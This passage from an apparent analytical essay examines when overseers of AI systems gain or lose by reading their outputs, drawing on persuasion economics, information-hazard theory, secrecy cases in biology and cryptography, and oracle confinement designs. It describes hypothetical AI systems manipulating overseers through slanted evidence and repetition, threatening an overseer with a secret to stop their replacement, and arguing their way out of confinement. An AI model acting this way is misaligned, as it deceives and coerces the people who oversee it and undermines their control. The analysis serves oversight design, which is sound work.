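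This gives a sceptical overseer more reassurance than general advice to be careful, but the proof holds only if she discounts all the evidence by the same fraction and knows how the author selected it. It doesn't protect an overseer who discounts only the passages she dislikes. Her scepticism also won't stay secret for long. Pan and colleagues describe how an author who sees only a reader's decisions can work out how strongly she reacts to evidence. The author starts with stronger evidence than necessary and weakens it in small steps, because evidence that is slightly too strong does the author little harm, while evidence that is too weak fails to persuade her. The bound on the author's total loss from not knowing her bias at the start is only about a third larger after a million decisions than after a thousand. A system that writes to the same overseer every day is well placed to learn her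 bias this way.

The author can also gain by delivering the evidence in instalments. This makes no difference to a reader who updates correctly, but Azrieli and Das show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that it often helps the author when the reader is conservative. An overseer who relies on her own caution should therefore ask for one document rather than several notes in sequence.

Long reports also make it easier for a reader to treat several statements of one fact as independent facts, a mistake de Clippel and Zhang call correlation neglect. Suppose a test result is 1.2 times as likely for a safe change as for an unsafe one. The overseer starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety and needs 6 to 1 to approve. If she counts the result once, her odds rise to 4.8 to 1 and she refuses. If the system presents it in the summary, the risk analysis and the conclusion, and she counts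 it three times, her odds rise to 6.9 to 1 and she approves. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that an author with enough such statements can get close to whatever outcome he wants from a reader who makes this mistake.

### Readers who do not know how the author chose

In the courtroom example, the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor ordered. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where this is realistic, such as clinical trials, whose sponsors must enter the design in a public register before they enrol anyone. An overseer rarely has a register of the tests that an AI system ran but did not report.

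People also tend not to ask what a source has left out. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* reports experiments in which a news source passed on information selectively, depending on what its audience already believed. A substantial fraction of participants averaged only the items they saw, as if nobody had selected them.

An author can mislead without withholding anything. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) examines how authors persuade by interpreting facts the reader already has. Suppose an investor knows that an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. If he assumes that one success rate governs all her companies, and initially considers every rate equally likely, he should give the sixth a 57 per cent chance. The entrepreneur's friend says that she changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Counting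 only those three raises the estimate to 80 per cent.

Suppose the friend is wrong, and she had the same success rate at all five companies. His story that her rate changed after the first two still fits the record better, giving it a probability of 8.3 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent under the true account. An investor who picks the better-fitting story will pick the wrong one, because he forgets that the friend chose where to draw the line after seeing the record. A longer record can make matters worse by offering more places to draw it. An AI system could argue in the same way that incidents from before its last update no longer count.

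Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that this kind of persuasion can leave readers worse off on average than if they had stuck to their own interpretation. Using a second system to argue the other side only partly solves the problem. Competing systems have to offer explanations that make the known facts look unsurprising, and people barely change their beliefs in response to facts that look unsurprising. The overseer may therefore keep roughly her initial view even when the facts should have changed it. This protects her from a bad approval, but she loses about as much as she would by reading neither report.

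### Reading under a stricter rule

Before deciding not to read a system's output, an overseer can change the conditions under which she reads it. If she chooses the tests herself and writes down in advance what each result would mean, the system loses most of its ability to select favorable evidence or explain the results in its favor.

She can also bind herself to a stricter standard of proof. Suppose she approves only when the probability that a change is safe reaches 95 per cent, although 86 would make approval worthwhile. The system's best test then lets through about a fifth of the unsafe changes instead of two-thirds, and her gain per decision rises from 0 to about 5.5. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) generalises this result. If a decision-maker knows what the author wants and what evidence he could gather, she can get the best of that evidence by responding to anything weaker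 with the act he likes least. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) gives a related result for a reader who can take the author's preferred act only with limited probability. Tighter limits never hurt her when there are two possible states of the world, but they sometimes do when there are three or more.

A strict standard works only if she keeps to it. When a test leaves her 90 per cent sure, approval is worth 3 and refusal is worth 0, so she will want to make an exception. If the system predicts that she will make exceptions, it will supply the weaker test. If she does keep to the standard and no available test can make her 95 per cent sure, she will refuse every change, including the safe ones.

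Like a strict rule, the reader's access to information can change what the author supplies. Whitmeyer (2019), in *Bayesian Elicitation*, shows that a decision-maker can sometimes learn more from an agent by blurring her own view of what he sends, because he then worries less that she will use the information against him. Under broad conditions, the blur serves her as well as a binding rule about how she will respond. Conversely, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing facts is costly, better outside information can leave a reader worse off, since those who hold the facts may disclose less. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, find that just being able to investigate further can also leave a reader worse off. These results are consistent with the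 judge's guarantee, which holds for one fixed investigation but not once the author adapts to what the reader can see.

### Threats that never arrive

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) summarises the standard economic view that nobody should avoid valid information unless ignorance gives a strategic advantage. It traces the idea of ignorance as a commitment device to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

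Schelling's basic case is a threat. A blackmailer gains by threatening only if the victim hears the demand in time to comply, so he has no reason to threaten someone he knows he cannot reach. Being unreachable therefore helps the victim only if the blackmailer learns of it beforehand. If he believes his letter arrived, he may carry out the threat against someone who never received it.

The same holds for an overseer who fears that an AI system with access to company mail might threaten to reveal a secret unless she cancels its replacement. A filter that removes such messages before she sees them deters the system only if the system understands that no threat can reach her. Otherwise, the filter only deprives her of a warning. A better arrangement sends threats to a security team that has no power to cancel the replacement. The company then learns that the system makes threats, which it needs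 to know, and the threats don't reach the person who could give in to them.

### A game that punishes the informed player

Schelling's victim avoids a message, but a player can also do worse by learning a fact about the world. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* retells a game by Martin Osborne in which this happens. A chooser and her partner face one of two equally likely states. The partner can trust her or play safe. The chooser can take a moderate act or one of two greedy acts, one right for each state. With Osborne's adjustable number set to one quarter, the payoffs are as follows, with the partner's first.

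| | Moderate act | Right greedy act | Wrong greedy act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Partner plays safe | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.75 | 1, 0 |

If neither she nor her partner knows the state, a greedy act has an even chance of being the right one and earns her 1.5 on average when he trusts her. She therefore prefers the moderate act, which guarantees her 2 if he trusts her. Her partner can work this out, so he trusts her and both get 2. If she learns the state and he knows that she has, the right greedy act is always better for her than the moderate one. He expects her to choose it, so he plays safe and she gets 0.75.

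She can't avoid this loss by promising to disregard what she knows. Osborne notes that a person deciding alone can ignore information she doesn't want, but in a game the other players respond to her having it. She loses only because her partner knows she is informed. If she could learn the state in secret, he would still trust her and she would get 3.

If the partner in the game is an AI system, trusting the overseer could mean writing frankly about its doubts and errors. The overseer's greedy act would be to use those admissions in a way that makes the system regret them. The game then gives her a reason to leave the system's private notes unread, but only if its frankness depends on what it expects her to do and she would be tempted to act greedily. If she could promise to use the notes only in ways the system has no reason to fear, she could read them all.

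Her promise not to look doesn't have to be absolute either. If the partner thinks she knows the state with probability *q*, trusting her is worth 2 × (1 − *q*) to him and playing safe is worth 1, so he keeps trusting her as long as *q* is at most one half. She can therefore look in up to half the cases, chosen at random, and average 2.5, which is more than she would get by never looking. If she looks more often, he stops trusting her and her payoff falls. The one-half threshold is specific to this game, but reading a random share can be better than both always reading and never reading.

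### Ignorance as self-discipline

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti model a game between one person's present and future selves. The person gives extra weight to the present, so her later self will want things that she now regards as mistakes. For example, someone who fears the health risk of smoking enough to abstain may decline to find out how large it is, because a reassuring figure might lead her later self to smoke at a risk she would not accept today.

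An overseer under pressure to launch can have the same problem. Suppose a launch brings an immediate benefit of 4 and a later harm that is equally likely to be 6 or 12. In January, when the benefit and the harm both lie ahead, she gives them full weight and wants no launch in either case. On launch day in June, she will give the later harm only half its weight. Without further information, she expects a harm of 9, counts it as 4.5, and holds back. If a free assessment shows that the harm is 6, she counts it as 3 and launches, for a net loss of 2 by her January standards. If it shows that the harm is 12, she holds back. The assessment leaves her worse off by 1 on average, so in January she would prefer that nobody carry it out.

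This argument requires a reader with a predictable bias, a present plan that is already the safe one, and a way for the reader's earlier self to keep the AI system's output from her later self. In a company, the two selves are often different people, such as a board that sets policy in January and a manager with a deadline in June. Unlike the arguments about threats and trust, this one does not require the AI system to have any information, and it applies even to a finished report whose author no longer exists.

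The conclusion is also easy to reverse. If the harm were equally likely to be 2 or 16, the average would still be 9, but the assessment could now lead to a launch that is worth 2 even by January standards. The board could also keep the assessment and remove the biased decision-maker by making the June decision itself.

### Keeping an agent at arm's length

Jacques Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) concerns an employer who wants to threaten a worker with dismissal for poor results. Results depend on effort, ability and luck. An employer who watches closely will sometimes learn that a worker with poor results is able but was unlucky, and will want to keep him. The worker knows this, so the threat is less credible and he works less hard. An employer who sees only results has no reason to make exceptions.

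Suppose that effort lowers the worker's payoff by 1, dismissal lowers it by 5, and effort cuts the chance of failure from 50 to 20 per cent. If every failure leads to dismissal, effort reduces his expected loss from dismissal by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so he makes the effort. If the employer hears explanations and forgives three failures in five, the reduction is only 0.6, so he stops making the effort.

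An overseer could adopt the same stance towards an AI system by withdrawing any version that disables a log, without reading its explanation. This has an advantage that is absent from Crémer's model, since an AI system can write a good excuse for almost anything. But the rule disciplines the system only if withdrawal, or whatever triggers it, affects how the system behaves. That could happen through training, or because the system anticipates withdrawal and acts to avoid it. The company must also be able to bear the losses from withdrawals, or the threat won't be credible even if nobody reads the explanations.

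In safety work, leaving a system's explanations unread loses valuable information, because some of them will be true and may contain the only description of a fault that the next version shares. The overseer can recover much of this information by deciding on the withdrawal first and passing the explanation to engineers afterwards. The engineers must have no way to reverse the decision, or the system will again have an incentive to write explanations that persuade them to do so.

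### Watching conduct or watching results

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between observing an expert's actions and observing their consequences. The expert wants to appear able. If the employer can see his actions, he has a reason to do what an able expert would be expected to do, even when his own information favors a different choice. A fund manager who has found an unfashionable bargain may instead buy what everyone respects. The employer then gets a worse decision, and able and mediocre managers look alike. Prat works out when an employer does better by committing not to observe the actions. Observing the consequences does not create the same pressure to conform.

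An AI system's written reasoning is a kind of conduct, and its finished work is a kind of result. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks careful, the system has a reason to produce careful-looking text whether or not it reflects how the system reached its answer. Prat's argument applies only if the system has useful information that it would suppress to look good, and if the judgement of its reasoning affects something that shapes its behaviour. A researcher who reads the reasoning but doesn't let it affect that system's training creates no such pressure.

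Prat's employer can also judge by results, since she can wait to see how the investments turn out. An overseer worried about sabotage may see no results until the damage is beyond repair, and until then a competent saboteur's work looks like anyone else's. The argument for not watching conduct is weakest where results come late or can't be undone, because the overseer then has only conduct to judge by.

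### Making a promise not to read believable

Most of these arguments require that the system can tell whether anyone reads its output and has reason to believe a promise not to read it. Both conditions are hard to meet. An overseer who has promised not to look still gains by looking in secret, as the chooser in Osborne's game does, and the system has no way to check whether she has. It may also have learned from public documents that companies search their archives after an incident, which would give it reason to doubt the promise.

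Physical arrangements help more than assurances. A company can avoid storing the text, or encrypt it and give an outside body the only key. If it plans to open the archive after a serious incident, it should say so from the start, because later systems would learn from one unannounced exception to disregard the promise.

Training offers a way round the problem of belief. If the text never enters the reward calculation, the reward can't favour text that pleases a reader, whatever the system believes. Some oracle designs use this by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. Engineers can check the calculation line by line, which nobody can do with a private decision not to read. However, a team can still reward attractive reasoning indirectly if it reads the reasoning of ten trial versions and keeps the version it likes best.

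The benefit of not reading a system's output depends on how much current systems adjust to their readers. Anthropic found that in Claude Mythos 5 the effects are mostly on presentation. If that is the only effect, an overseer who stops reading gives up the content of the text in exchange for a somewhat plainer style. The strategic case for not reading would be much stronger if a system were shown to hide from its readers faults that it openly records elsewhere.

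### A safety policy or an alibi

People also choose ignorance because it lets them do what they wanted to do. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. When they could see all the amounts, 74 per cent chose the equal split. Another group saw only their own amounts. There was an even chance that the stranger's amounts were swapped, so that the stranger got $5 if the participant took $6, and $1 if the participant took $5. Participants could find out which version they were playing with one free click, but 44 per cent did not. Among those in this group who were playing the original version, only 38 per cent chose the equal split.

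That experiment had only a few dozen participants, but the finding has held up. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40 per cent of participants avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. Those who chose to see the information also made generous choices about 7 percentage points more often than people who received it without asking. That pattern fits the idea that many who avoided the information wanted an excuse, although generous people may also be more curious about others.

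Discomfort is another motive for avoiding information. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes, and 16 per cent did so for the type that most participants considered more serious. An overseer who becomes more inclined to leave reports unread as warning signs accumulate should suspect that discomfort is her motive too.

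These are small choices by people with no professional duty to look, so the 40 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often overseers would abuse a policy of not reading. But the decision to launch an AI system has an uncomfortably similar structure. The company gains from the launch, strangers bear much of the risk, and an unread evaluation lets everyone say they did not know. An honest comparison of the gain from reading with the loss from being misled has to include those strangers' losses, or it will only confirm what suits the company.

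The two cases differ most clearly in what a person may do while she remains ignorant. The participants who didn't click could still take $6, and without that option their ignorance would have been useless as an excuse. The overseer who leaves the sixty-page report closed keeps the approval step and the daily work it requires. A manager who launches without opening a safety evaluation is doing what the participants did. An organisation can write this into its rules by granting no permission on the basis of an unread output and always keeping the more cautious arrangement in force when an output goes unread.

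Courts in common-law countries have a blunter remedy, the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat a person who deliberately avoided confirming a suspected fact much as if he had known it. A company could likewise hold its overseers responsible for the contents of any output they decline to read. Ignorance would then no longer serve as an alibi, but an overseer who feared being talked into a bad approval would still have a sound reason not to read. She would also be glad for a colleague to read the output and act on it, whereas someone looking for an alibi would prefer that nobody did.

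The colleague's reading helps less when the policy is meant to let the system write as if it had no reader. If he can stop a launch, the system has as much reason to write for him as for her, and if he can't, his reading protects nobody. A company that leaves private reasoning unread to keep it honest also avoids some embarrassing discoveries, so it can't entirely remove the suspicion that it wanted to avoid them. It can let an outside body read a randomly chosen share of the reasoning, announced in advance, and accept that the system will write a little more guardedly as a result.

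## Outputs that are dangerous to know

An overseer can make a slanted report safe to read by setting a strict standard of proof or by giving up the power to act on it, but neither step helps when the content is true and dangerous. If an appendix to the sixty-page report explained how to break into widely used software, an overseer who read it might later mention the method to someone, lose her laptop or come under pressure to reveal it.

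### Types of information hazard

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which sorts the risks of true information in two ways. One goes by the form in which information travels, such as specific data or a general idea, and the other by the effect it has, such as strengthening an enemy. A text can belong to several types at once. These are the ones that bear most on an overseer:

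| Type | Source of the risk | A case an overseer might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The break-in method in the appendix |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, or proof that something is possible | One sentence stating that a common cipher has a flaw |
| Attention hazard | A pointer to the most potent of many known options | A list of a model's answers ranked by danger |
| Enemy hazard | Information that makes an opponent stronger | A stolen archive of test results |
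| Knowing-too-much hazard | Knowledge that makes its holder a target | A reviewer whom a foreign agency tries to recruit |
| Commitment hazard | Knowledge that weakens a person's ability to commit | A blackmail message |
| Temptation hazard | Information that draws a person towards what she wants to avoid | Details of a shortcut around a safety rule |
| Evocation hazard | A vivid presentation that sets off a harmful state of mind | A graphic description of violence |

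Bostrom doesn't count false information as an information hazard, but he does count true statements that mislead a reader because of her other beliefs. Some persuasion by AI systems works this way. He doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are. His list of hazards can help an overseer recognise one, but it gives her no reason to think that a particular text contains one.

The type of hazard matters when she chooses a disclosure policy. A summary that leaves out the working steps removes most of a data hazard, but it may not reduce an idea hazard at all, because it still contains the idea. Bostrom notes that merely showing something can be done makes it more likely that someone will try to repeat it.

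Safety testing also creates hazards. Bostrom observes that the better defenders become at finding their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary, who would otherwise have to search a huge number of options. A team that asks a model ten thousand dangerous questions and files the answers by severity has done much of that search for the adversary. This is an argument for never requesting some outputs, and for keeping only the scores when no one will use the answers.

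### Harm to the reader and harm through the reader

The first four types in the table cause harm when the information passes from the reader to someone else, while the last four harm or weaken the reader. Policies that help with one group can make the other worse.

Reviewing some material can harm the reviewer. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said that the material they had to watch damaged their mental health. This harm depends on how much each person sees, so an employer can reduce it by dividing the work among more people, blurring images or having someone rewrite the text in dull prose. But a dull description of a break-in method is as usable as a vivid one, and dividing the review among more people gives more of them the chance to leak it.

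A person can have good reason to pay to keep others from learning something she has no use for herself, as Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld remark in their study of paying to avoid free data. The overseer has no use for the break-in method, since her decision about the approval step doesn't depend on how it works. She should therefore want the appendix kept from everyone who doesn't need it, including herself.

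At least one security engineer still has to read enough of the appendix to get the flaw repaired. If nobody reads it, the flaw stays in the software, thousands of firms remain exposed, and the system can write the same method for its next user. It makes sense for nobody to read an output when no one could do anything useful with its content. For example, if a model answers a test question with a long-known recipe for a poison, the developer may only need to know that it answered.

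### How many people should read it

If each of *n* readers has the same chance *p* of leaking a text, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting the text leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent for five readers, 19 per cent for 21, and 63 per cent for 100. Real readers are not fully independent. Colleagues who share a badly protected server can all lose a text in one theft, and in that case protecting the server helps more than cutting the number of readers.

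More readers also catch more mistakes. Suppose a secret text has a fault that will cost 100 if nobody notices it. Each reader has an even chance of noticing it and a 1 per cent chance of causing a leak that costs 500. The expected total cost is 100 with no readers, 55 with one, 35 with two, 27 with three, 26 with four and almost 28 with five, so four readers is best. Having no readers becomes the best choice only if a leak would cost more than 5,000, fifty times as much as the fault. Even this calculation makes not reading look better than it is, because it assumes that an unread text can't leak, when thieves can copy a file that nobody has opened.

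Readers may also disclose something on purpose because they think it right. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most favourable view of acting makes the decision, and that view is probably too favourable.

Suppose that publishing a result would do net harm of 1, and that each reader's estimate of its effect is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A reader who publishes whenever she estimates a net benefit will mistakenly publish about 16 per cent of the time. Among five such well-meaning readers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent, and among 21 it is 97 per cent. If the five agree to publish only when a majority favours it, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

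The reverse mistake happens when anyone can veto publication. If publishing would do net good of 1 and each of the five could block it, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 58 per cent. A company that lets every reviewer classify an AI system's output as too dangerous to share will therefore suppress some findings that other people need. A majority rule protects against both mistakes only while everybody follows it, and one person who breaks it can still leak the output.

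### What secrecy costs: the debate in biology

Biologists have debated dangerous information for longer than AI developers have. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and colleagues (2019) argued that security rules designed for dangerous materials work poorly for dangerous information. They recommended that scientists try to anticipate hazards before starting the work, compare how much a result would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most favours the good ones.

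Keeping information secret because it seems dangerous can make the danger harder to assess. In 2013, researchers in California reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it, so other laboratories could not easily check the claim. When US government scientists later tested the toxin, an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

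Trying to withhold information can also draw attention to it. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams working on bird flu to leave details out of their papers. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and by the time both papers appeared, the dispute had made them famous. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

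The debate has since moved from whether to publish towards who should have access to which parts. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink, in *Biosecurity in an Age of Open Science* (2022), supported managed access to risky data and code because researchers increasingly post everything online, with no one deciding who should see it. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues applied such a scheme to AI outputs. They had found that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that evaded the screening software used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. They worked privately with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and gave the sensitive data to a non-profit that reviews each request for access.

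Other scientists have chosen to warn openly. In 2024, a group of 38 published their concerns about "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of life. They judged that building one was probably at least a decade away, which left time to agree on limits. A warning is easiest to justify when defenders can act on it before attackers can. An overseer who learns of a flaw that anyone could exploit immediately should instead start by telling the people who can repair it.

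### Images that testers may not create

The law already restricts who may see some outputs. Sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in most countries, and in the UK and elsewhere the ban covers realistic images made by AI. A developer can't prompt an image model to test whether it will produce them, because generating one would be a crime.

Leaving the output unread doesn't solve this, because the offence of making an image doesn't depend on a human viewer. A developer could still commit it by generating images that a program classifies and erases before anybody looks. The strongest policy, never asking for the output, is the only one that clearly stays within the law.

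Developers therefore test indirectly. They can check separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, so child-protection groups advise developers to keep the two kinds of material apart in training. Researchers can also find known illegal images without looking at them. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched a public training set by comparing digital fingerprints and using automated classifiers. He found more than 3,200 suspected entries, and outside organisations with the legal authority to check them confirmed about 1,000. Fingerprints identify only images already catalogued, so fingerprinting would miss almost everything that a model newly creates.

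In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, to test models directly for this material under set conditions. Testers would remain subject to the ordinary offences unless regulations were in force and they were authorised under them. A British authorisation would also be no defence abroad, and US federal law had no matching exemption at the time of the proposal.

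Without authorisation, a developer cannot measure how often its model produces illegal images for a determined user, or test whether a safeguard that works on legal substitutes also works on illegal images. If authorised testers run these tests, the developer can learn the rate from them without any of its own staff seeing an image. The testers still see some images, which is a reason to keep their number small and strictly limit how much each one views.

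### Answers that only cleared staff can mark

When a model is tested for knowledge of nuclear weapons, the grades may be more secret than the answers. A developer's staff can read what the model writes about weapon design, but most of them can't tell if it is right. Government scientists with access to classified information can, but if they told the developer that an answer was correct, they would confirm the secret.

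OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 system card for the model o1 that it had no access to classified information for its evaluations, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. Anthropic instead let the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, test its models. Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 that the agency shared only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, which did not publish the results.

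Giving a mark for each answer would be dangerous even without any explanation, because someone could submit the same question with four candidate answers and learn which was right. One overall score for a hundred questions reveals much less, but it is also less useful to the developer. It cannot show which answer was dangerous, whether a later version still gives that answer, or whether the model failed because it lacked knowledge or because it held back. The developer's own staff also cannot rerun the test whenever they change the model.

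The agency can return some of this information in a reduced form. In 2025 it gave Anthropic indicators for telling worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones, and Anthropic used them to build a filter. The filter lets Anthropic act on what the government knows without having that knowledge itself. However, Anthropic must trust the agency's choice of indicators, and outsiders must trust both the agency and Anthropic.

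### Two weeks of closed review

When an AI system finds something new that may be dangerous, no law or classified answer determines who may read it. Anthropic faced this in November 2026, after an internal Claude model produced new results about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data even from future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published on 30 November so that others could check the work.

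One of the four papers describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption standards. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare relies on ML-KEM. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based systems. Anthropic also supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning, and AI models compared the formal statements with the papers. The early readers could therefore concentrate on what the results meant for real systems.

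Several of those readers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, explains why the attack does not currently threaten the standards. Even against their smallest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack gains its advantage as a quantity called the degree grows, but both standards fix the degree at 256 and add components to reach higher security levels. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, so even these experts did not rely on reading alone.

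A few people reading for two weeks could tell Anthropic what the attack would cost now, but not how far others could improve it. The panel expects improvements in the near future, and considers it a key question whether they will make practical systems cheaper to break. Anthropic can learn that only by letting many more cryptographers work on the problem. Publication did little to help criminals, who can't run an attack of that size, and it gave defenders time to prepare. The panel also urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. If a company publishes only its successful attacks, others can't tell whether a system resisted a long search or was never tested.

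The secret leaked even in this short period. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Charles Hoskinson, one of the many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Posting one lets a person keep the text secret and prove later that he knew it, but anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by computing its hash. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched. The paper came out the same day, so the leak did little harm. But it is a useful warning about estimates of *p*, because Hoskinson was trying to keep the secret.

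Rumours did more damage. They built up for two weeks and included false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older encryption method that still secures much of the internet. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer added to the speculation by linking to an unpublished statement on the panel's website. Germany's cybersecurity agency then had to assign experts to the RSA claim. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) notes that the panel had not explained on its website how it chose incidents or would publish its findings. A promise to publish by a set date, and a statement that the results did not concern RSA, might have prevented much of the alarm at little risk.

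### A warning without the details

Two days after Anthropic published, US officials disclosed that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting encryption now in use. The agencies gave no details and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to newer methods faster. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that one such discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice results (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it through classified channels, and he would not name the affected algorithms.

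The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for the lattice papers, because the discovery concerns systems that people rely on today. Even with the details withheld, other researchers can learn from the announcement that there is something to find, which is Bostrom's idea hazard. Leaving out the algorithms' names only makes their search longer. Officials accepted that risk to get operators to act. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so each month of delay exposes more of it.

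Withholding information burdens operators. The NSA's guidance lists several encryption methods for them to find and remove, but doesn't indicate that anyone has broken or weakened those methods. An operator who uses five of them can't tell which to replace first, and may replace all five when replacing one would have been enough.

The companies also lose the help of outside cryptographers, except for the few whom the government lets in. The rest can't tell them whether the discovery extends to other algorithms or whether a proposed repair works. Because nobody is free to tell other developers what to look for, a developer may not recognise the method if its own model writes it. Its staff could then leave the output in an ordinary archive, where far more people can read it than are allowed to know the secret.

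## Designs on paper in which answers go unread

Secrecy limits who may read an output once it exists. A designer can instead decide, before the system writes anything, that some of its answers will never reach a person or that it can give only a few permitted ones. Most of these designs are for question-answering systems, or oracles. They address an old worry that a confined system can still act on the world through its answers alone.

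### Talking one's way out of the box

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned this worry into a game for two people. One plays a confined AI and the other plays a gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper has not released the AI by then, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released him. He later played three more games for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped.

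After the July game he wrote fuller rules. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. It wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to the release. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it is providing one, and within the game the cure works. Neither player may ever reveal anything except the outcome.

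The games prove little, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Because of the secrecy, nobody else can check which argument worked or whether a gatekeeper was just playing along. The gatekeepers also knew they were releasing a person, not an AI, and in the two 2002 games this cost them no more than $20. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose, although a real system might also have something real to offer. Even if the five games were a fair sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The games do give some reason to distrust people who say they have no chance of being persuaded, since McFadzean lost after saying he could imagine nothing that would move him.

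The rules also forbid the gatekeeper from turning away from the screen, talking to friends or sharing the decision with a committee, which are the policies an overseer would most want to try.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Even in a perfect box, it could try bribery, blackmail or feigned goodwill, or give advice whose side effects led to its release.

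### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, in which an oracle has unlimited skill and at least one possible answer would get it released. If release brings the highest reward, an oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. Engineers could prevent this by switching the oracle off after every answer, before anyone reads it, and giving no reward. But then a true answer would bring no more reward than a false one, so the oracle would have no incentive to be useful.

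Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, separates the answers that people read from the answers that earn reward.

1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter.

2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.

3. A random device decides whether an erasure event, *E*, takes place. The chance is small, say 1 in 100.

4. If *E* does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

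5. If *E* happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the true value of *F*, and pays a reward that depends on how close the answer came.

The reward is therefore

I_E × S(*F*, *o*),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 misses by 2 either way and scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 or −16, which averages −8.

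There is a general recipe for such rules. Take any smooth curve *g* that bends upwards everywhere, write *g*′ for its slope, and let

S(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*).

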